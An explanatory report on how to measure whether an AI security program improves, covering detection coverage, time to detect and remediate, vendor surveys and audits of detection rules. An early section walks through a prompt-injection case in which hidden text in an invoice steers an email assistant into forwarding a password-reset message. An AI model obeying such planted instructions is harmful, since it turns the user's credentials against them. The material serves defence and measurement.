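# How to tell whether an AI security program is improving: detection coverage, time to detect and time to remediate

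## What an AI security program defends and what its metrics count

An AI security program is the set of people, technical controls and routines that an organization uses to protect its AI systems from attack and misuse. It includes engineers who limit what a model can reach, filters that screen its inputs and outputs, analysts who read alerts, and red teams, who test the system by attacking it with permission. Such a program seldom starts from nothing. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), assumes that an organization already runs a cybersecurity program and fits AI into it.

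The people who fund and oversee an AI security program want to know whether it is improving. The easiest numbers to get measure activity, such as prompts blocked, tests run and tickets closed. All of these can rise for a year while an attacker gets in as easily as before. Numbers that describe the state of the defenses are harder to produce, and they depend on terms that two teams in the same organization can define differently, such as the start of an attack or a completed fix.

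### What needs protecting, and from whom

*Security-First AI* (Tallam, 2025) defines AI security as protecting data, models and computational pipelines from unauthorized access and manipulation by adversaries. Megas and colleagues also list prompts and agents among the components to secure.

A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, matter most to an organization that trains its own model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Training data shapes the weights, and retrieval data (documents the system looks up while it answers) shapes individual answers, so tampering with either changes the system's behavior. Prompts include the operator's standing instructions, which may contain business rules or secrets. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, such as a mail client, a database or a code interpreter. It holds the passwords, keys and access tokens for those tools,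 and an attacker who controls the agent can do whatever these credentials allow.

Tallam classifies attackers by how much of the system they can see. White-box attackers know the model's architecture, parameters and training data, gray-box attackers know part of this, and black-box attackers can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Any customer of a commercial model has black-box access, which is enough for several known attacks. In model extraction, the attacker queries a model systematically and builds a copy from the answers. Model inversion reconstructs sensitive training data from outputs, and membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training set. Data poisoning requires a different kind of access, because the attacker must get corrupted examples into the training data. A test result holds only for the level of access the testers had, so a low success rate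 for outsiders does not show how well the system would resist someone with a stolen copy of the weights.

An attacker needs no account to exploit an AI agent, only a way to put text in front of it. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads, so that the system follows the attacker instead of its user. Suppose an assistant can read an employee's mailbox, write summaries and send mail in the employee's name. An attacker sends an ordinary-looking invoice with a request at the bottom, in white letters on a white background, to find the latest password-reset message and forward it to an outside address. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the model receives the employee's request and the invoice as one stream of text, with no reliable marker of whose words carry authority. It may then follow the instructions in the invoice, using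 its legitimate tools and the employee's credentials. A defender who watches only for guessed passwords and malicious programs would find neither, and the forwarded message would look like ordinary mail from the employee.

### What makes AI systems harder to measure

Megas and colleagues write that the behavior and weaknesses of AI systems depend more on context than those of other computer systems, are harder to predict, and are harder to verify and diagnose when they appear. These differences complicate measurement in several ways.

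A language model usually chooses each next piece of text by a weighted random draw, so the same input can give different outputs. An invoice that hijacks the assistant on one run may do nothing on the next. A single blocked attempt therefore shows very little. The attack's success rate over many runs, such as 5 out of 100, is more useful.

The system under test also keeps changing. Operators swap models, rewrite standing instructions and retune guardrails (the filters and rules around a model that block unwanted inputs and outputs). A vendor that supplies the model may also change it without any action by the customer. A detection rate measured in March applies to the model, instructions and guardrails in use at the time, and may not hold in June.

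A conventional software flaw usually has a patch, and a scanner can confirm that each machine has it. But some AI vulnerabilities, as Megas and colleagues point out, are inherent to the model, its training data or the systems used to train it. The operator of the email assistant can filter incoming messages, require the employee's approval before anything goes to a new address, or remove the sending tool. Filtering makes an attack less likely to succeed and the other two measures limit the harm, but the model remains susceptible to planted instructions. Because whoever closes the ticket could otherwise decide what counts as remediated, the team needs to set a threshold in advance, such as fewer than 1 success in 100 runs of a stated set of attacks.

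### Five measures of posture

Posture is the state of the defenses at a given date. Two of the five posture measures are percentages of a list of attacks. MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, maintains two widely used lists. MITRE ATT&CK catalogs the techniques that attackers use against general computing, such as phishing or password theft, and groups them by tactic, meaning the attacker's aim at that stage. MITRE ATLAS does the same for attacks on AI systems. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, describes ATLAS as a more focused complement to ATT&CK that covers machine-learning pipelines, language-model applications and agents. A program needs both, because ATLAS covers attacks like the instruction in the invoice, while ATT&CK covers the use of an administrator's stolen password to copy model weights.

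| Measure | Formula | What has to accompany the number |
|---|---|---|
| Detection coverage, overall | Techniques the program can detect ÷ techniques on the list | The list, its version and the standard of proof |
| Detection coverage, critical categories | Critical techniques the program can detect ÷ critical techniques on the list | The same, and the rule for choosing what is critical |
| Mean time to detect | Sum of (time of recognition − time of attack start) ÷ number of recognized attacks | The rule for dating the start |
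| Mean time to remediate | Sum of (time of verified fix − time of recognition) ÷ number of weaknesses remediated | The test that verifies a fix, and the number of weaknesses still open |
| Gap-register size | Gaps open at the last count + gaps newly recorded − gaps closed | Severity, age and the rule for closing a gap |

The gap register is the program's list of known, unresolved weaknesses in its defenses, each with an owner, a severity and a date.

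"Can detect" is the least precise phrase in the table. Suppose a program works from a list of 80 techniques. It has written detection rules for 60 of them, and in tests the rules have produced an alert that an analyst could use for 36. Its coverage is 75 percent if it counts every technique with a written rule, and 45 percent if it counts only those with a usable alert in tests. Both figures are correct, but a program that reports the first in January and the second in July will appear to have lost much of its coverage. The list of techniques also changes. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, announced a switch to monthly releases, so the coverage percentage should appear with the version of the list used.

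Coverage also differs from the detection rate, which is the share of attacks run in a test that raised a usable alert. Coverage counts techniques, and an attacker can usually carry out one technique in several ways. A program that detects one of those ways may count the whole technique as covered.

### One incident, timed

It is hard to decide which dates to record for the two time measures, even though they look simpler than coverage. Suppose the attack on the email assistant succeeds as follows.

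| Event | Time | What happens | Use in the time measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack starts | Monday 09:00 | The invoice arrives in the mailbox | Time to detect begins |
| Alert | Monday 09:20 | A mail rule flags a password-reset message going to an outside address | Inside time to detect |
| Human recognition | Monday 13:00 | An analyst opens the alert and sees what happened | Time to detect ends; time to remediate begins |
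| Containment | Monday 14:00 | The team takes away the assistant's permission to send mail | Inside time to remediate |
| Fix deployed | Thursday 14:00 | The assistant returns, with an approval step for new addresses | Inside time to remediate |
| Fix verified | Next Monday 13:00 | The red team repeats the attack with variations and stays below the agreed success threshold | Time to remediate ends |

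On these definitions, the time to detect is four hours and the time to remediate is seven days. A team that stops the detection clock at the alert would report 20 minutes for the same events. A team that stops the remediation clock at containment would report an hour, while a team that stops it at deployment would report three days and an hour. A program can improve its figures a great deal by changing where it stops each clock.

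Time to detect ends when a person recognizes the attack, because an unread alert protects nobody. If an automatic control stops the attack before anyone looks, the time of containment deserves its own entry, because the defense worked faster than the time to detect shows. Time to remediate ends when the fix is verified, because a deployed fix may not work, and one failed attack on an AI system is poor evidence that it does. If a red team finds a weakness that nobody has yet exploited, there is no attack to detect, so only time to remediate is measured, starting from the finding.

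Published definitions allow for these disagreements. *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024), NIST's general guide to the subject, defines mean time to detect as the average time a problem exists before someone finds it. In the example, the "problem" could be the attack, which was four hours old, or the assistant's weakness, which had been there since its launch. The guide also lists mean time to recovery and mean time to repair, which share the abbreviation MTTR with mean time to remediate, so writing the term out avoids comparing a restored service with a repaired weakness. Both time measures are averages, so a few very long cases can dominate them. Time to detect also excludes attacks that nobody recognized.

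### Choosing the critical categories

An overall coverage figure gives every technique on the list the same weight. A program under pressure to raise it will sensibly start with the techniques that are easiest to detect, which may not be the most harmful. In the earlier example, the program has tested alerts for 36 of 80 techniques. Suppose 12 of the 80 are critical and the program detects 4 of those. Over the next quarter, the team adds 16 detections, all for techniques outside the critical group. Overall coverage rises from 45 to 65 percent, while critical coverage stays at 33 percent. A board that sees only the overall figure can't tell that the program is no better at detecting the worst attacks, so the program needs to report critical coverage separately.

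Whether a category of techniques is critical depends on the harm if the program misses an attack, the organization's exposure to it, and evidence that attackers actually use the techniques. Schroeder and colleagues argue more generally that neither the likelihood of an event nor its impact is enough by itself to decide which measures to prioritize. Harm corresponds to impact, while exposure and actual use both bear on likelihood.

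How a company ranks threats depends a lot on its exposure. A company that rents a model through a vendor's interface holds no weights, so theft of weights isn't a critical threat to it, even though it would be serious for the vendor. The same company may have given an email agent access to every employee's mailbox, which makes prompt injection one of its most critical threats. For evidence that attackers use a technique, the company can check the ATLAS website, which now has a filter for the maturity of techniques. Cunningham and Dotter present the filter as a way to tell emerging threats from mature ones.

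Evidence of real use should carry less weight than harm and exposure, at least for AI systems. Many of the techniques are new and few organizations look for them, so attackers may be using a technique even if no cases have been reported. High harm and high exposure seem enough to make a category critical. The opposite mistake is to give too much weight to recent, widely reported attacks, and Schroeder and colleagues warn that recency bias often sways such choices. The program has to choose its critical categories before it sees the results, because a team that may reclassify techniques afterwards can reach any critical coverage it likes.

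### Activity, posture and outcome

Activity metrics count work done or events handled. Posture measures describe how strong the defenses are on a given date. Outcome measures record the effects of attacks on the organization, such as incidents, stolen records, hours of downtime and money lost.

Suppose a guardrail blocked 10,000 prompts last quarter and 30,000 this quarter. The guardrail may have become better at recognizing attacks, but the count could also have risen because the service has three times as many users, one attacker ran a script, or someone set the filter so strictly that it now blocks ordinary questions. Organizations care most about outcomes, but serious incidents are rare, and a year without one may mean only that no capable attacker tried. Posture measures respond faster than losses do and are more closely related to the defenses than counts of work are, provided their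 definitions stay the same.

NIST instead sorts measures into four types in its two-volume guide (Schroeder et al., December 2024), which replaced a 2008 edition.

| Type | What it examines | Example from Schroeder and colleagues | Counterpart in an AI security program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Progress in putting controls in place | Percentage of systems with up-to-date patches | Percentage of agents whose tool use the team logs |
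| Effectiveness | How well the controls work | Change over five years in the percentage of incidents due to badly configured access controls | Percentage of test injections that raise a usable alert |
| Efficiency | Timeliness of the controls | Mean response time set against the cost of the incident | Mean time to detect and mean time to remediate |
| Impact | Effect on the organization's mission | Known costs of breaches at industry peers | Losses from incidents that involve AI systems |

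The types overlap with activity, posture and outcome but don't match them exactly. Detection coverage is an implementation measure if a written rule counts as proof of coverage, and an effectiveness measure if only a tested alert does. This is a good reason to distrust a coverage figure reported without saying what counted as proof.

The guide is helpful on activity counts, but not always consistent. Schroeder and colleagues observe that the mean time to remediate a vulnerability gives a more precise view of patching than the number of vulnerabilities patched in a year. They say the average number of port scans per day (probes of a network for open entry points) could be accurate but irrelevant to an organization concerned with keeping its website available. They also warn that a badly designed phishing test, in which a company sends its own staff fake malicious emails, can show a better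 success rate while revealing less about how prepared the staff are. Yet they recommend completion rates, alongside quiz results, for judging security training, and give the share of the budget spent on security controls as an example of an impact measure. Both measures are quantitative, which is the guide's main focus, but completion rates count activity and budget share is an input. An organization could double either one without becoming safer.

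NIST's newer work on AI adds little here so far. The draft by Megas and colleagues goes through the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework and notes what AI changes about each. One outcome is that the organization evaluates and reviews how well it manages cybersecurity risk. For securing AI systems, the entry reads "Standard cybersecurity practices apply." Specific measures appear only for AI that defenders use: precision (the share of alerts that are right), recall (the share of real attacks that raise an alert) and the rate at which humans override the system. The draft's advice to set criteria for triaging AI-related incidents and to create new categories for them is more useful in practice, since a team cannot compute a time to detect for attacks on its AI systems if its records do not separate those attacks from other incidents. The draft is not final, and the project page,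 NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the public comments as under review. NIST has since replaced "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence, in the project's name.

### Defensive difficulty

All these measures are proxies for defensive difficulty, which no dashboard shows directly. Defensive difficulty is the time, skill, money or number of attempts an attacker needs to beat the defenses. A program improves when defensive difficulty rises for the attacks that matter. A proposed metric can therefore be tested by asking whether it would change if, and only if, the defenses became harder to beat.

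The number of prompts blocked fails on both counts. It rises with traffic alone, and it can fall either because better defenses drive attackers elsewhere or because the defenses got worse. Megas and colleagues describe a detection model that keeps learning from daily activity on a network. An attacker repeatedly sets off its alarm without disrupting the network, until the model learns to treat the behavior as a false alarm and stops alerting. The weekly alert count then falls, just as it would if attacks had declined.

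None of the five posture measures passes the test outright either. Coverage drops when MITRE adds techniques to the list, even though the defenses haven't changed. It stays flat when a team replaces a weak detection with a robust one for a technique it already counted. Mean time to detect falls when attackers become noisier, and mean time to remediate falls when the team takes the easy tickets first. The gap register grows after a thorough red-team exercise, even though that exercise is often the most useful work of the quarter. Each measure can still help in judging defensive difficulty if the program holds the other influences steady or reports them alongside it.

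The attack success rate comes closer, because it measures the outcomes of actual attempts. If an injection succeeds in 5 runs out of 100, an attacker needs 20 attempts on average. If a new approval step cuts that rate to 1 in 100, the attacker needs 100 attempts, so the defenses are five times harder to beat by that attack. This arithmetic assumes that the attempts are independent and that the attacker learns nothing from failing. An adaptive attacker, who studies the defense and changes the attack in response, may need far fewer attempts.

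## Activity counts and self-reports

Few security dashboards show an attack success rate. Counts of activity are more common, such as prompts blocked, red-team tests run, findings closed, policies adopted and staff trained. Ali Nouman, writing for ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, says traditional security reports contain similar items, including vulnerabilities closed, policies implemented and controls deployed.

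These counts are popular because the guardrail, the ticketing system and the training platform record them automatically, so nobody has to run an experiment. They also nearly always rise. A growing company has more users and more AI systems each quarter, so there is more to block, test and fix. Some counts, such as the number of employees who have ever taken the AI security course, are cumulative and can't fall.

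Activity counts are useful mainly because they show effort and capacity. The number of tests a team ran last quarter shows whether it had any chance to find something by testing. If analysts receive 400 alerts a week and get through 250, they will fall behind however skilled they are, and a manager needs both numbers to see it. A new program also has little else to report, because it has no earlier test results to compare with and too few incidents to average. For its first few months, an honest report to the board may consist mostly of counts. These counts become misleading if the board treats them as evidence of how well the defenses work.

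### How a rising count can mislead

In a hypothetical case, a guardrail faces four times as many attacks in the second quarter as in the first, and every attack it misses succeeds.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks attempted | 1,250 | 5,000 |
| Attacks blocked | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Block rate | 80% | 80% |
| Successful attacks | 250 | 1,000 |

If attempted attacks rise from 1,250 to 5,000 and a guardrail blocks 80 percent of them in both periods, the number of blocked attacks rises from 1,000 to 4,000. A dashboard that reports only this number shows a fourfold improvement, even though each attempt still has a one-in-five chance of succeeding and 750 more attacks succeed than before. The number can rise even when the guardrail gets worse. If the guardrail had blocked only 3,000 of the 5,000 attempts, blocks would have tripled while the block rate fell to 60 percent.

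To report the rate instead, the program has to estimate it by sending attacks of its own and counting how many get through. The guardrail's log isn't enough to calculate the rate, because it identifies only the attacks that the guardrail detected, and the 250 it missed look like ordinary traffic.

A different weakness of test counts is that they can rise while coverage stays the same. A red team might run 500 tests in one quarter and 5,000 in the next, but the extra tests only reword prompts for the same 12 techniques. If the program lists 80 techniques, 68 remain untested. The extra runs do give a better estimate of each tested technique's success rate. For a technique that succeeds 5 percent of the time, about 42 independent runs (500 divided by 12) give a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, and 417 runs reduce it to about 1.1. The real gain is smaller because reworded prompts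 resemble one another.

Closure rates don't reflect differences in difficulty. A team might have 100 open findings, 90 of them easy (a missing log entry, an outdated library) and 10 hard (an email agent that can send anything to anyone). If it closes all the easy ones and none of the hard ones, it can report 90 percent closure. But if it counts each hard finding as 20 times as serious as an easy one, it has closed only 90 of 290 points of risk, or 31 percent. The factor of 20 is a judgment, but so is counting every finding equally, which is a worse one. Splitting the closure rate by severity, as the penetration-testing company Cobalt does in its published figures for AI weaknesses, would show that the serious findings were still open.

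### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated the idea in the 1970s in work on British monetary policy. The law can apply even when nobody cheats. Without a target, the number of tests is a fair sign of how thoroughly a red team examines a system, since testers who try more ideas run more tests. Once the team has to reach 5,000 tests by June, it looks for the easiest test that counts, which is a reworded copy of an old one. The number of tests keeps rising, but it no longer indicates thoroughness.

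The closure rate has the same flaw. A team told to close 90 percent of its findings will start with the easy ones, and it may record one small weakness as three tickets so it can close all three.

The number of blocked prompts is a different case, because nobody was trying to raise it and it rose only because attackers sent more. It would mislead even a team without targets, because it lacks a denominator, such as the number of malicious prompts sent. Goodhart's law would apply only if managers began to reward blocks. The operator could then raise the count by tightening the filter until it also refused harmless questions.

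Adding a denominator doesn't fix a bad target, but it helps to pair each target with a second number that gets worse when people take the shortcut. Blocks can be paired with the share of harmless prompts refused, tests with the number of distinct techniques, and closures with the severity and age of what remains open. A target for the effort an attacker needs would be harder to meet by rewording prompts, although a team could still meet it by hiring weak testers.

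### The argument that dashboards improve while exposure grows

Nouman's post for ISACA extends the criticism from single counts to the whole dashboard. He argues that traditional indicators are based on the assumptions that assets are stable and that humans drive the threats. Neither assumption holds in a company that is adopting AI. Employees start using AI tools that the security team doesn't know about (shadow AI), software accounts multiply, and attackers use AI to automate reconnaissance. The team can then improve its patch rates and meet more compliance milestones on the systems it knows about while the number of systems it doesn't know about grows.

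In a hypothetical example, a team patches 90 of its 100 systems one year and 98 the next, but in the meantime employees connect 60 AI tools that nobody records. The reported patch rate rises from 90 to 98 percent, while the share of all systems that the team has patched falls to 61 percent.

Nouman's argument is logically sound, but he doesn't support it with data. He gives no measurements of exposure and no example of an organization whose dashboard improved before a breach. He wants metrics to predict the probability of a breach, but offers no evidence that the ones he proposes do. These include the share of AI use that is visible, the number of non-human identities and the traceability of automated decisions. Some would be useful even if they don't predict breaches, because a complete inventory supplies the denominator that activity counts lack. Another of his proposals, reporting on the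 maturity of AI governance, comes close to the count of policies that he criticizes.

Two surveys by organizations that don't sell security products provide some of the missing data. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) covers people in IT audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology. The share who report that their organization has a formal, comprehensive AI policy rose from 28 percent in 2025 to 38 percent, and the share who report that it trains all employees on AI rose from 22 to 33 percent. Yet 56 percent don't know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, and 39 percent don't know whether there is a documented process for doing so.

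This fits Nouman's view that paperwork is ahead of control, but the evidence has limits. ISACA gives no earlier figure for the halting question, so readiness may have improved, worsened or stayed flat while policies spread. A respondent may also answer "don't know" because of their role, as when a privacy officer is unaware of a shutdown that the operations team rehearses every month. ISACA also has an interest of its own because it sells training and credentials in AI security.

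The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) is more encouraging. According to AB magazine, its survey had 804 respondents from 92 countries, including executives, academics and public-sector security leaders. The share of organizations with a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment rose from 37 percent in 2025 to 64 percent in 2026. That year, 40 percent of all organizations reviewed their tools periodically and 24 percent assessed them once. Because AI systems keep changing, the 40 percent is probably the better indicator of lasting practice. Neither figure shows whether an assessment ever found a weakness or stopped a deployment.

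### HackerOne's survey of security leaders

The most quoted figures on AI testing come from HackerOne (2026), which sells testing services, including bug bounties and AI red teaming. In January and February 2026, it surveyed security leaders at organizations in six countries with revenue of at least $250 million. *The Expanding AI Attack Surface* gives the sample size as 303. Of the respondents, 94 percent said their organizations operate more AI or machine-learning systems than a year earlier, and 66 percent said they "formally test most systems," where "most" means 61 percent or more.

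HackerOne subtracts the 66 percent from the 94 percent and calls the difference a 28-point "AI Security Gap." The difference doesn't measure anything, because the two percentages describe different things and can include the same organizations. For example, a company that added one chatbot and tests everything it runs counts toward both. The more meaningful number is the 34 percent who formally test 60 percent or less of their systems.

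In that group, 89 percent reported AI-related attacks or vulnerabilities in the past year, against 84 percent of all respondents, which implies about 81 percent for organizations that test most of their systems. The two groups have roughly 100 and 200 members, and even in a random sample of that size, the margin of error on the difference would be about eight points, as large as the difference. HackerOne also reports that organizations testing at least 91 percent of their systems are 16 percent less likely to report an incident, and concludes that coverage reduces the likelihood of one. A one-time survey can't establish that, because organizations that test nearly everything may also have larger budgets, fewer AI systems or more cautious managers. The 84 and 89 percent figures are also hard to interpret because they combine attacks with vulnerabilities, and a team that tests more should find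 and report more vulnerabilities.

HackerOne also writes that AI risk "compounds" as deployments scale. Organizations with eight to ten AI systems reported 82 percent more types of attack and 2.4 times the attack costs of organizations with two. But they have four to five times as many systems, so on these figures the cost per system is roughly half as high. In *Some CISOs Feel Prepared for AI, Some Don't*, a HackerOne article on the same survey, Stephens adds that attacks and costs rise with the number of AI systems even where organizations use more testing methods. HackerOne sells testing, so this result goes against its commercial interest and is more believable than most of the others. It doesn't show that testing fails, since larger and more exposed organizations probably buy more of it.

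According to Stephens, only 55 percent of the respondents said they fully track unsanctioned AI use. The rest can't know how many AI systems they have, so their answers about what share they test are guesses. IT Brief New Zealand also misreported the findings, saying that 89 percent of organizations lack comprehensive testing. The 89 percent is the share of low-testing organizations that reported attacks or vulnerabilities.

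### Confidence and the monitoring of agents

Another widely repeated finding is that executives became more confident about their AI agents while the share they monitored hardly changed. In *How to Measure AI Agent Security Coverage*, a post for the agent-security company Akto, Bhagyashree reports that average monitoring coverage stayed near 52 percent over four months while the average number of agents doubled. Confidence in agent visibility rose from 82.6 to 91.8 percent over the same period. Bhagyashree calls this a 15.5 percent increase, but it is 9.2 percentage points, or 11 percent in relative terms.

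The figures come from Gravitee, which sells software for managing interfaces between programs and, more recently, AI agents. IT Brief UK reports that the research firm Opinion Matters ran the first survey for Gravitee, with 500 respondents in the United States and 250 in the United Kingdom. The respondents held senior technology posts, such as chief information officer, in organizations with more than 250 employees. The news site nocode.tech dates the follow-up to April 2026.

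Accounts of the first survey disagree about its main result. Open Source For You's *1.5 Million AI Agents At Risk* reports that 47 percent of agents were neither monitored nor secured, which would leave 53 percent covered. In *52% of your enterprise AI agents are running without a security log*, t49qnsx7qt-kpanks reports that 47.1 percent were monitored or secured. Depending on which account is correct, coverage either fell by about one point between surveys or rose by about five. It is also unclear what the confidence question asked. Bhagyashree describes confidence in visibility, while nocode.tech says the original 82 percent were confident that company policies prevent unauthorized actions by agents. If Gravitee changed the question between surveys, the nine-point rise in confidence could come from the wording.

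Even if the figures are right, they compare two kinds of opinion. The monitored share is also an estimate by the respondents, who may not know how many agents their company runs. The finding still illustrates the problem with reporting a count without the total. A company that goes from 100 agents to 200 and monitors 52 percent throughout can report that it doubled its monitored agents, from 52 to 104, even though its unmonitored agents also doubled, from 48 to 96.

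Security staff gave very different answers to similar questions in other surveys. The Paypers reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, asked about visibility in a survey that Token Security commissioned. *Global CISO Insights 2026*, from the identity-management software seller Okta, covers chief information security officers (CISOs) and other security executives. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) describes a survey that Enterprise Management Associates conducted for Cequence Security.

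| Source | Who paid | Respondents | Confidence | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | Token Security | 418 | 68% highly confident in their visibility | 82% discovered shadow agents in the past year |
| Okta | Okta | 306 | 47% confident they can identify all AI agents | 46% confident they can centrally control what agents access |
| SecureWorld | Cequence Security | 202 | 94% confident that agents have no more access than they need | 33% had done the work to ensure it |

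Wording may explain much of the gap between 47 and 68 percent, since "identify all AI agents" is a demanding standard and "visibility" is a vague one. Because of such differences, figures from separate surveys aren't comparable enough to show a trend. Pairs of questions, one about a belief and one about a related fact, are more informative. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 68 percent of respondents were highly confident and 82 percent had found agents they didn't know about, so at least half must have been in both groups. Those answers can be consistent, since a team that has just completed a search may feel confident because of what it found. The answers in the Cequence survey are harder to reconcile, because most of those who were sure about their agents' access had not done the work that would justify their confidence.

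### Sponsors and maturity scores

A sponsor can influence a survey without falsifying anything, by choosing the questions or the headline result. The agent-security company Zenity paid for another Cloud Security Alliance survey, *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents*, and helped write the questionnaire. HackerOne chose its 28 points as the headline. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Salt Security’s State of AI and API security report* (2026) observes that most of the research its analysts see shows a gap between the deployment of AI agents and the programs meant to protect them. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the sponsors sell something to close the gap. Vendor surveys are a poor guide to the gap's size, though it may well be real, since the World Economic Forum also finds that about a third of organizations have no process for assessing AI tools.

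Maturity scores turn self-reports into a grade based on which practices an organization has adopted. The score can show which practices are missing and help a team decide what to build next, but it can't show whether those practices would stop an attack. An average can also hide the worst weakness. Suppose a program rates itself from 1 to 5 in five areas, with a 2 each for policy, training, inventory and monitoring and a 1 for agent permissions. A year later it has written policies and trained everyone, so policy and training both score 4. The average has risen from 1.8 to 2.6, but the agents can do as much damage as before.

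Vendors also publish maturity tiers for whole industries. SecurityInfoWatch's *NeuralTrust Survey Finds CISOs Struggling to Secure AI Agents* reports that the vendor NeuralTrust surveyed more than 160 security leaders and placed nearly half of enterprises in its "Reactive" tier and fewer than 10 percent in "Proactive." In NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026*, however, 46 percent had not yet started with AI agents. For a company that runs no agents, a low tier indicates a lack of preparation rather than a weak defense.

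Government auditors have checked self-awarded scores against evidence, though for general computer security, not AI specifically. iTnews' *Fed govt cyber resilience unchanged since last year* describes an Australian audit of 18 public bodies. Five had rated themselves at the required level, "managing," but only one had appropriate evidence for the rating. Missing evidence doesn't prove that a control is missing, but iTnews' *Gov should seek 'external assurance' of cyber security maturity* reports that a parliamentary committee later endorsed the auditors' concern about a "persistent optimism bias." However, an earlier Australian National Audit Office audit of three bodies found that two had reported their compliance accurately. The office also warned that shortcomings in the maturity model could lead organizations to overstate their compliance inadvertently.

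The UK government stopped relying on self-assessment alone for similar reasons. The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) reports that officials used "limited and subjective data" from departments to estimate that 25 percent of government organizations met the minimum standards in 2022. From April 2023 they brought in independent reviewers, who assessed 58 of the 72 critical systems that 35 departments had rated themselves. The new data showed low maturity in basic controls, including asset management, monitoring and response planning, and the National Audit Office concluded that resilience was lower than the government had estimated. The new scheme examined particular systems against a different standard, so the results don't show how much of the earlier error came from optimism. A senior official told members of Parliament that relying on self-assessment had probably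 been "unrealistic," Computer Weekly reports.

Self-assessment becomes more useful when someone tests the controls behind it. IDM's *Parliament House Falls Short on Essential Eight* describes an audit of the department that runs the Australian parliament's network. The auditors found limited evidence for the department's earlier self-assessments, but control testing supported the one for 2024–25. They still judged seven of eight mandatory security strategies below the required standard. An AI security program can apply the same check with little effort by having someone from outside the team pick ten of the controls it has scored each quarter and ask for a record of each one working.

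## Audits of detection rules and attack-technique maps

An auditor who wants better evidence than a questionnaire can read the program's detection rules. A detection rule is a stored search over log records that raises an alert when certain values appear. Because the rules are written down, two auditors can count them and get the same answer. The audit usually produces a coverage map, a grid of attack techniques with the "covered" ones in green.

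### How a coverage map is made

Whoever writes a rule also tags it with the technique it is meant to detect. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024), a study of commercial security products, describes a rule that raises an alert when someone runs a Windows utility with the command that clears event logs. The rule is tagged with the ATT&CK technique Indicator Removal, because attackers clear logs to hide their activity. Software then collects the tags from all the rules and colors each technique on the ATT&CK grid that has at least one. The coverage percentage is the share of the grid that is colored.

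MITRE's *Analytic Coverage Comparison* (2024) counts the rules for each technique in four public collections of detection rules. Making a full map is now cheap. *Stop Measuring ATT&CK Coverage* (2026), by the security strategy writer Rick Howard, mainly criticizes such maps, but it also describes an open-source tool that produces one for a company's Microsoft security products in about 10 minutes, for about 15 cents in fees.

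A green cell on a technique map doesn't show how many rules cover that technique. Carbon Black, a security product, had 142 rules for a single technique, in which attackers run malicious code through a trusted system program. In each of the three products that Virkud and colleagues compared, between 10 and 13 percent of all techniques had exactly one rule.

One rule can also count toward several cells on the map. About 15 percent of the rules in the study had more than one tag, and a Splunk rule about programs that launch PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, had six. NetSPI's *Painting a Threat Detection Landscape* gives the example of a command that changes one Windows setting and belongs to two techniques and three tactics. A team can therefore raise its coverage by adding tags to existing rules.

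### What counts as proof

Teams use at least four standards of proof for calling a technique covered. Each standard in the table includes the requirements of the row above it.

| Standard of proof | What the team has to show | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A rule exists | A rule with the technique's tag | Nobody collects the data that the rule searches |
| The data is collected | Logs that contain every field the rule needs | The rule's logic is wrong |
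| The rule fired in a test | A usable alert after someone carried out the technique | An attacker carries it out another way |
| Several variants detected | Usable alerts for several distinct ways of carrying it out | An attacker uses a way that nobody has listed |

Some teams count a technique as covered once they collect data that could reveal it, even if they have no rule to detect it. This is very weak proof of coverage. TrustedSec's *Building a Detection Foundation* ranks types of log data by how many ATT&CK techniques they can help detect. Records of new processes (programs starting up) rank first with 452, a number that evidently includes sub-techniques, the catalog's finer subdivisions. A company that switched on these records could mark all 452 as covered without writing a rule.

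A log can also be collected but lack the fields a search needs. An article from the training organization SANS describes an analyst who searched web proxy logs for file hashes, the digital fingerprints of files. The data was arriving and the tool was running, but the search could never have found anything because those logs don't contain file hashes. A scorecard that Mitropoulos made for SANS avoids this confusion by grading data quality, visibility and detection coverage separately.

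A successful test is much stronger evidence, but it covers only one way of carrying out the technique. SpecterOps' *Part 13* (2024), from a series on detection engineering, builds on a comparison of five tools that list who is logged on to a computer. The tools get the same result in different ways, so a rule that detects one may miss another. The article concludes that a single test case is not enough to establish coverage.

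An honest coverage report gives a number for each standard. In the earlier example of 80 techniques, the program had written rules for 60 and got usable alerts in tests for 36. Suppose it also found that the necessary data was arriving for 50 and that it could detect several variants of 14. Its coverage would then be 75 percent by written rules, 63 percent by available data, 45 percent by usable alerts and 18 percent by detection of several variants. Ten rules can't fire because their data isn't arriving, and connecting the missing logs may be the team's easiest repair.

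### Coverage in three commercial products

Virkud and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign copied three commercial rule sets in October 2022. Carbon Black monitors laptops and servers for signs of attack, while Splunk and Elastic search logs from many sources. The researchers removed untagged rules and those the vendors marked as outdated or unfinished, then compared the rest with the 191 techniques in version 11 of ATT&CK.

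All three are general IT security products, and the rules are four years old, so the study can't show how well anyone detects attacks on AI systems. It is still the most careful examination of coverage as a measure, and an AI security program that maps its rules the same way will have the same problems.

| | Carbon Black | Splunk | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged rules | 867 | 911 | 473 |
| Techniques with at least one rule | 105 (55%) | 100 (52%) | 92 (48%) |
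| Coverage by high-risk rules only | No risk score | 25% | 26% |
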